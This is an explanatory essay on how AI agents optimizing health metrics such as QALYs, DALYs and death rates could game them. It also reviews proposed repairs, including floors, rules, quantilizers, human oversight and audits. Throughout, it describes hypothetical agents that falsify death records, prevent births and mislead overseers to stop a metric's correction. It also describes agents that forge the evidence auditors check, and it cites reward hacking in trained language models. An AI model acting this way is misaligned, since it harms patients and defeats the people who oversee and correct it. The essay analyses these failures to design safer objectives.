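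These results make it hard to identify a single true exchange rate for a model, like the one that can be calculated from the QALY formula. They also make it harder to test a model before using it in health care, because a model that values lives equally in a neutral questionnaire might not do so when it drafts a hospital's triage policy. Trhlik and colleagues did not test medical tasks, so it is unknown how much the values would change there.

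### Whether the preferences affect behaviour

A model could answer questions about lives consistently without trying to bring about the outcomes it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven more recent models. They first estimated each model's preferences between outcomes, including saving different numbers of people of various nationalities and religions. The estimates correctly predicted 94.4% of choices not used to make them.

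They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. If the models had cared about the outcomes as a person might, they should have worked harder for the ones they preferred.

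Entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. The judges could detect better work, because urging a model to do well raised its win rate to 76.8%. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, however, the models' entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written without a stated cause.

This is good evidence that the exchange rates don't reveal goals that these models pursue whenever they can. It is less reassuring about medical decisions, because a program that ranks patients for a scarce treatment makes the kind of choice that Mazeika and colleagues studied. Such a program could treat patients unfairly even if it had no motivation to do anything beyond ranking them.

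Language models may also be able to predict what people want from their own lives. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans chose between pairs of life stories that differed in income, length of life, working conditions and other features. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This suggests that a model could help value things that life expectancy and QALYs leave out. But the participants chose lives for themselves, so the study can't settle how to divide care between different people. The interviews behind the QALY weights have the same limitation.

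### Instructions and rewards

A language model told to reduce deaths doesn't necessarily look for the action that gives the lowest death count. It can use what it has learned from human writing to infer that the user wants better treatment, rather than a lower count achieved by closing the office that registers deaths. This makes it a poor match for the hypothetical agent that takes a metric literally. None of these studies built a language model whose only goal was a health metric.

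Language models trained with rewards sometimes learn to game the way their work is graded. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a small language model to score well with a program that predicted which answers people would prefer. A larger, more reliable program of the same kind provided the true score, which was 16.37 before this training. Training without a penalty for departing from the model's earlier behaviour lowered the true score to 9.16, while training with the best penalty raised it to 16.94.

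A hospital could give a model a sensible instruction even if the model's developer had trained it on a bad reward. If the developer rewarded the model for reducing the number of deaths in the hospital's records, training would reinforce any behaviour that lowered that number, including discharging patients who were about to die.

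## Which repairs make a health metric safer to optimize

A designer who wants a safer objective can change the metric, add rules about which actions the agent may take, or limit how hard the agent searches. Health services have used some of these repairs against ordinary gaming of metrics, with mixed results, but nobody has tried them on an agent that could change who is born or rewrite a death register.

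### Extra weight for the worst off

NICE gives extra weight to QALYs gained by patients with severe conditions. Its committees compare the future QALYs that patients can expect under current treatment with those of the general population of the same age and sex. If patients lose at least 12 QALYs, or at least 85% of what they could have expected, each QALY gained counts as 1.2. If they lose at least 18 QALYs, or at least 95%, it counts as 1.7.

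Suppose a drug adds 2 QALYs and costs an extra £100,000. At £35,000 per QALY, the same money would buy 2.86 QALYs elsewhere, so the drug causes a net loss of 0.86. With a weight of 1.7, the drug's gain counts as 3.4 QALYs, and the result becomes a net gain of 0.54. NICE asks for both figures. It accepts that recommending such a drug can reduce total health, because it sees an ethical reason to value these patients' gains more.

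*The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, by Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, explains that NICE also chose the weights to cost about as much as an older rule, which favoured life-extending treatments for patients with less than two years to live. The weights average 1.116 when applied to 464 earlier decisions, and they averaged 1.125 in 91 decisions under the new system. Whether they match what the public values still needs research, according to recommendations from a public dialogue that NICE ran.

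Severity weights don't block any of the three ways to get a better number, and they give an agent a new reason to make people sicker. Suppose patients would have 10 QALYs without their illness and have 2 with the existing treatment. A cure gains 8 QALYs at a weight of 1. If the agent first withdraws the existing treatment, leaving patients with 0.4 QALYs, the cure gains 9.6 at a weight of 1.7, which counts as 16.3. After subtracting the 1.6 QALYs lost by withdrawing treatment, the agent still scores 14.7 instead of 8. NICE avoids this by comparing new drugs with established practice in the health service, which the company selling the drug doesn't control.

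For treatments of very rare diseases, NICE can also give extra weight to large gains. The weight rises from 1 for a gain of up to 10 QALYs per patient to 3 for a gain of 30 or more. This partly reflects the intuition that capping many teeth isn't worth as much as saving a life. But three treatments that each add 10 QALYs to the same patient's life would count as 30 QALYs if NICE assessed them separately, and as 90 if it assessed them as a package.

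### Multiplying QALYs instead of adding them

Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal (2014), in *Normative foundations for equity-sensitive population health evaluation functions*, study a more thorough change, which multiplies people's QALYs together:

$$\text{score} = \prod_i q_i t_i$$

Under this formula, doubling a life of 10 QALYs is as good as doubling a life of 40. Rankings for a fixed population provably follow the formula if and only if they satisfy six basic axioms and the further rule that a given percentage increase in lifespan is equally good whoever receives it.

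Suppose an agent could take 10 QALYs from someone who would otherwise have 20, and use the resources to give one extra QALY each to people who would otherwise have 60. If it maximizes the sum of everyone's QALYs, it will do this whenever more than 10 people benefit. If it maximizes the product instead, the victim's loss halves the score and each beneficiary raises it by a factor of only 61/60, so the agent needs 42 beneficiaries. Multiplying protects the victim better, but a powerful agent could easily find 42 people to benefit.

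Multiplication also leads to strange priorities at the other extreme. Keeping a dying newborn alive for a day instead of an hour multiplies the score by 24, the same as enabling a child who would have died at three years and four months to live to 80. Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal acknowledge that the formula may be too sensitive to inequality in large populations, and describe milder versions.

If the agent can add people, the unit of time can determine whether a short life raises or lowers the score. A baby who lives for six healthy months multiplies the score by 0.5 if the formula counts in years, but by about 180 if it counts in days. The choice of unit makes no difference in a fixed population.

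### Several metrics, with a floor under each

A designer can also give the agent one metric to improve and require it to keep certain others at or above a set level. In the earlier example of a country with 100 units to divide between preventing deaths and freedom, an agent minimizing deaths spent all 100 on preventing deaths and reduced the value to the people from 12 to 10. With a floor of 36 units for freedom, it would spend 64 on preventing deaths and 36 on freedom. The value would be 14, close to the maximum of 14.1. The theorem that omitted goods fall to their minimum still holds, but the designer has raised the minimum.

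English ambulance services worked under a similar arrangement in the early 2000s. Their main target was to reach 75% of calls that might be life-threatening within 8 minutes. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that only three services met it in 2000–01, while 26 of 31 did in 2004–05. Staff alleged that some services had moved ambulances into towns, where they could reach more calls in time. Another target, to reach 95% of these calls within 14 minutes in urban areas or 19 in rural ones, limited how long people elsewhere could wait. Less urgent calls had no 8-minute target, and the share reached within 8 minutes hardly rose.

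Using QALYs and DALYs together can partly prevent an agent from improving its score by changing who exists. Preventing a birth usually lowers both totals, and adding one usually raises both. An agent required to increase total QALYs and reduce total DALYs therefore couldn't meet both requirements through either change alone, but it could still meet them by curing diseases.

However, the agent could use a medical advance to offset a reduction in births. In the steady country with 10,000 births a year, everyone lives 80 healthy years, so each year's newborns will have 800,000 QALYs. Suppose the agent minimizes DALYs but may not let this figure fall, and it finds a way to extend everyone's healthy life to 85 years. About 9,412 births would now produce 800,000 QALYs, so the agent would prevent the other 588. With a reference lifetime of 90 years, this would reduce DALYs from 50,000 with all 10,000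 births to about 47,000. A minimum number of births would stop this, though the agent could still choose which children were born.

A floor also works only as well as the records used to check it. If the agent can record 10,000 births that never happened, it can meet the floor that way.

### Counting only people alive today

The designer could list everyone alive today and score the agent on their future QALYs, wherever they live. The agent would then gain nothing by creating new people, and preventing births would no longer improve the score directly. It also couldn't raise its score by expelling the sick or killing the frail before the counting year, because those people would stay on the list and their lost years would lower the score. This prevents most ways of raising the score by changing who is in the population.

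Everyone born later loses out. Suppose a policy in the country of 800,000 would give each person alive today one extra day of life but take ten years from everyone born afterwards. The people on the list would gain about 2,200 years in total, while each year's newborns would lose 100,000. The agent would adopt the policy. It would also have reason to close maternity wards and schools for future children, since the money could help people on the list. Births could then fall even though the metric doesn't reward preventing them.

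Updating the list every year would protect children only once they were born. This year's agent could use up resources that next year's agent would conserve.

An AI system might end up with this problem without anyone choosing it. Eckersley notes that systems that learn their goals from people's preferences can only learn from people who already exist. This may commit them to a view that favours the present generation over later ones.

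### Rules against killing and preventing births

A more direct repair is to forbid certain actions, however much they would improve the score. Rules such as "do not kill" and "do not reduce births" would block many of the catastrophes that would score well on health metrics.

Rules against preventing births or killing people are hard to word. A ban on reducing births would also rule out offering contraception or advising people to delay pregnancy during a Zika outbreak. If the rule only forbids preventing births against the parents' wishes, the agent can try to change those wishes. A rule against killing leaves open whether the agent may stop paying for expensive care that keeps a patient alive.

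A rule against causing serious harm is also hard to apply to risk. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, notes that almost every action has some chance of causing serious harm, so an agent that had to avoid all such chances could do almost nothing. Allowing small risks requires an arbitrary limit. Suppose the limit is a one-in-a-million chance of causing a death, and a vaccine carries exactly that risk. Each injection is acceptable, but a campaign of a million injections has a 63% chance of killing at least one person. An agent could get around the limit by dividing a dangerous plan into small steps. The limit also gives no guidance when every option exceeds it, even though causing 1,000 deaths is plainly better than causing extinction.

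D'Alessandro's main worry is that rules designed to avoid harm could themselves favour ending procreation. The argument concerns deontology, a family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even if they have good results. Many deontologists hold that avoiding causing harm is much more important than providing benefits.

The argument runs as follows. Having a child creates someone who will feel both pain and pleasure. Causing pain harms them, and causing pleasure benefits them. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms. The expected benefits of being born are not dramatically greater than the harms, so having children is wrong.

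Pain in a person's life may not be enough to make creating them a harm. We usually call something a harm if it leaves a person worse off than they would otherwise have been, and a child with a good life would not have been better off unborn. One objection is that creating a child who will only suffer seems like a harm, even though that child wouldn't otherwise have existed. But this shows only that creating a life that is bad overall can be a harm, not that every pain in a good life is one.

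The demand for dramatically greater benefits is most convincing when one person suffers so that others can gain, and much less so when the same person suffers and benefits. For example, a dentist who fills a small child's tooth causes pain without meaningful consent, but we don't require the benefit to be enormous.

The claim about benefits depends on how large a difference counts as dramatic. As a rough illustration, someone who lives 80 years at a quality weight of 0.9 has 72 QALYs and loses 8 to ill health, a ratio of nine to one. Creating this person would easily pass if harms counted twice as much as benefits, but would fail if they counted ten times as much. D'Alessandro considers a rule like the twofold one but observes that the closer the weights come to equal, the more the rule resembles simply pursuing the best outcome.

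These objections make the argument unconvincing as a case against having children. They are less reassuring for a designer, because an agent would follow the rules it had, even badly chosen ones. D'Alessandro also describes versions of the argument with different premises, such as that nobody can consent to being born or that each new person will probably harm others.

An agent that accepted the conclusion might only refuse to help people have children. But if it wanted to minimize the number of forbidden acts it would ever commit, it might disable humanity now so that people couldn't later use it to create vast numbers of new people. This danger comes from treating the rule as another number to minimize. A rule that forbids each act of killing, even one that would prevent more killings later, avoids the danger. An agent following that rule could still try to persuade everyone to stop having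 children, though, and D'Alessandro doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between skilful persuasion and manipulation.

None of these rules prevents the agent from falsifying records. A designer would have to forbid that separately, while still allowing the agent to correct mistakes.

### Leaving some comparisons open

Since no complete ranking of populations can satisfy all the plausible conditions in Arrhenius's theorem, Eckersley proposes objectives that don't rank every pair of outcomes. The agent could judge one outcome better, judge the two equal, or leave the comparison open.

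In the earlier example, population P has 10 billion people with excellent lives and S has a trillion people with lives barely worth living. The conditions imply that Q is at least as good as P, R is at least as good as Q, S is better than R, and P is at least as good as S. The comparison between P and S can't be the only one left open, because the other three judgments imply that S is better than P. The same is true of any single comparison in the circle, so Eckersley proves that at least two must stay open. For example, the contradiction disappears if the agent is unsure both how Q compares with R and how P compares with S.

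The objective could instead give probabilities, such as a 70% chance that one population is better than another. Since the four judgments can't all be true, their chances of being false must add up to at least 100%, so at least one of them has a 25% chance or more of being false. In a circle of *n* judgments, at least one has a chance of 1/*n* or more of being false.

Neither result settles what the agent should do when it is unsure. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good, or do more research. He concedes that none is ideal. Doing nothing still affects who is born. Choosing at random could risk a catastrophe. If the agent treats options as equally good whenever it is unsure how they compare, it can accept every step from P to Q, R, S and back to P.

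Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would not take power from others unless those others threatened a wide range of goals. This is plausible for an agent that might be wrong about almost everything. But an agent unsure only whether to maximize QALYs or minimize DALYs would find more money and control useful either way. It would also be no less willing to falsify records, since false records can improve both numbers.

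### Limiting how hard the agent searches

A satisficer accepts any action that scores above a threshold instead of looking for the best one. This removes the pressure to go to extremes, but falsifying records can meet a threshold just as curing patients can. Chinese officials only had to stay under a death ceiling, and many still manipulated their figures. A satisficer might also build a maximizer, because that is an effective way to meet almost any threshold.

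Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more exact version called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected score, then picks at random from, say, the top 10%. It will almost never choose an action so strange that people would almost never choose it. MIRI's example of such an action is reducing cancer rates by giving people some other fatal illness.

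Suppose one in 10,000 plans that health officials might write involves destroying the death registry, and that this plan has the best score. A maximizer would choose it every time. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% of plans would choose it one time in 1,000, and one that picks from the top 1% would choose it one time in 100. Picking from the top 10% makes any plan at most ten times as likely as in the original distribution, so the expected harm is also at most ten times as high. Taylor shows that no other method gets a higher expected score within this limit on harm.

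The limit applies to each choice, so risks accumulate. An agent with a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying the registry each day would have a 31% chance of doing so within a year. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers perform poorly in repeated games and that their safety depends strongly on the starting distribution.

That dependence is a serious weakness for health targets because people already game them. An investigation described by Bevan and Hamblin found that around a third of English ambulance services had altered recorded response times. If falsified times produce the best scores, every plan in the top 10% of those based on how these services behave could involve falsification. A quantilizer may therefore make familiar kinds of cheating more common, even though it can make unusual catastrophes unlikely.

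Quantilization also gives up much of what a powerful agent could achieve. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that a system that picks an action at random from those of a good person is very unlikely to take over the world, and equally unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. It also considers starting from the actions of exceptionally capable people, which would make both outcomes more likely. In a newsletter discussion published by Forethought, a participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

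Even so, limiting the search is the only one of these repairs that guards against bad plans nobody has thought of. It also fits the theoretical result that some limited amount of optimization can do better than none.

### Keeping people in charge of the objective

People could also keep the power to change the metric when it goes wrong. Regulators do this routinely, but slowly. The US regulator, for example, took years to propose closing most of the loophole for research pancreases. A correction that slow can still repair a certification system, but it would come too late if optimizing the metric had already caused an extinction.

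An agent maximizing its present metric would also have a reason to prevent the correction. Suppose it has reduced recorded deaths from 10,000 a year to zero by closing the registry. Letting people reopen the registry would return the count to 10,000, so the agent would score better by misleading them than by admitting what it did. Human revision therefore works only if the agent can't block it or has no reason to try.

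Eckersley adds that human supervisors often miss important ethical principles and that their judgments about pairs of outcomes can contain the same contradictions the theorem describes. People may also be too reluctant to question a decision tool.

NICE's committees combine a metric with human judgment. NICE has no exact cost per QALY above which it must reject a treatment. Below £25,000 per QALY, a committee normally relies on the cost-effectiveness estimate, but it can still reject the treatment if it finds the assumptions implausible. As the cost rises towards £35,000, the committee has to discuss how certain the estimate is, which benefits the QALY figure misses and how the treatment affects health inequalities. Above £35,000, the case for the treatment has to be increasingly strong. The committee hears from patients and clinicians, and publishes its reasons.

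*Clinical and economic factors underlying QALY weights and severity modifiers* (2025) reports that, for treatments of very rare diseases, the QALY weights that committees applied usually differed from those in company submissions. In 2 of 16 cases, the committee reduced the weight because the gains were uncertain. However, *NICE’s new methods* argues that exceptions once made for special cases have become normal. If every treatment has a special reason for approval, the metric no longer protects the patients who lose out when money goes to those treatments instead of their own.

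The safeguard relies on an independent committee with enough time and the ability to check the evidence, and on companies having limited powers. A company can submit an optimistic model, but it can't choose who is born, withdraw the existing treatment or rewrite the health service's records. Suppose a committee would mistakenly approve one harmful proposal in 1,000. An agent that could draft 10,000 harmful proposals and predict the committee's decisions could submit only the ones that would pass, about ten. It would then be optimizing for approval, which is another proxy.

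### Audits and extra measures

Independent checks are the obvious defence against false records. In England, investigators counted ambulance calls at each recorded response time. The counts should fall smoothly as times get longer, but in some services they dropped suddenly just after 8 minutes, which suggested that staff had changed slightly late times to 8 minutes or less.

Bevan and Hamblin report an estimate that the most dramatic alterations improved a service's performance by at most 6%, while improvements since 1999 had been as large as 20%. So although the gaming was widespread, it didn't account for most of the progress. Besides exposing false improvements, an audit can keep people from dismissing real ones.

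Exposure didn't stop the falsification. In 2006, a government audit found that six of the 31 services had failed to record response times accurately. Another audit found that control room staff in Wiltshire had changed the times of nearly 600 of the most urgent calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Investigators had identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier, and its leadership had changed at least twice since.

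Services could also have gamed the target in ways that the recorded times couldn't reveal. Each service decided which calls were potentially life-threatening, and the share it put in this category varied fivefold between services. Bevan and Hamblin recommend adding measures of equipment and results, such as how often crews restart a patient's heart. If response times improve but this figure does not, someone should ask why. The recommendation is sensible because altering recorded response times doesn't restart more hearts, though a service might still falsify the medical record.

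Replacing one measure with another may also lead people to neglect what the old one covered. Ambulance services had a target to reach less urgent calls within 14 or 19 minutes, and performance got worse when the government suspended it for the first half of 2004–05. Regularly changing targets might make gaming harder to plan, but it carries the same risk of neglect.

Weaker incentives would reduce gaming but might also reduce improvement. Wales had the same 8-minute target as England but not the public ratings that could lead to managers losing their jobs, and its ambulance service reached fewer than 60% of the most urgent calls in time. *Beyond Targets* recommends a middle course in which central government, local services and the public agree on measures. Staff who believe in a measure have less reason to game it, which matters because checking data is expensive. This may work well with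 professionals who want their patients to recover, but it gives no protection against an agent whose only goal is the score.

A powerful agent could also defeat the audits that caught the ambulance services. Staff left a visible jump in the recorded times at 8 minutes because they changed them by hand. An agent could spread false times smoothly over the whole range and alter the hospital records that auditors would check them against. Audits therefore need at least one source of information that the agent can't reach.

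### The metrics before and after repair

The table pairs each metric with one of its worst failures and a repair that addresses it.

| Metric | Failure before repair | Repair | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths over all time | Prevents births | Rule against reducing births | Has no reason to prevent early deaths, since everyone dies once |
| Death rate | Expels or kills people at high risk | Fixed list of people, counted wherever they live | Postpones deaths until after the deadline; neglects people born later |
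| Life expectancy | Prevents the births of people likely to die young | Floor under the number of births | Chooses which children are born; confines people to keep them safe |
| Healthy life expectancy | Kills people who are ill before the counting year | Rule against killing | Moves ill people elsewhere; prevents disabled children from being born |
| Total QALYs lived | Creates vast numbers of people with poor lives | Counting only people alive today | Kills people with negative weights; neglects people born later |
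| Total DALYs | Prevents births, even to the point of extinction | Floor under total QALYs | Uses medical advances to offset fewer births |
| Any of these | Falsifies the records | Independent audits | Falsifies the auditors' evidence too |
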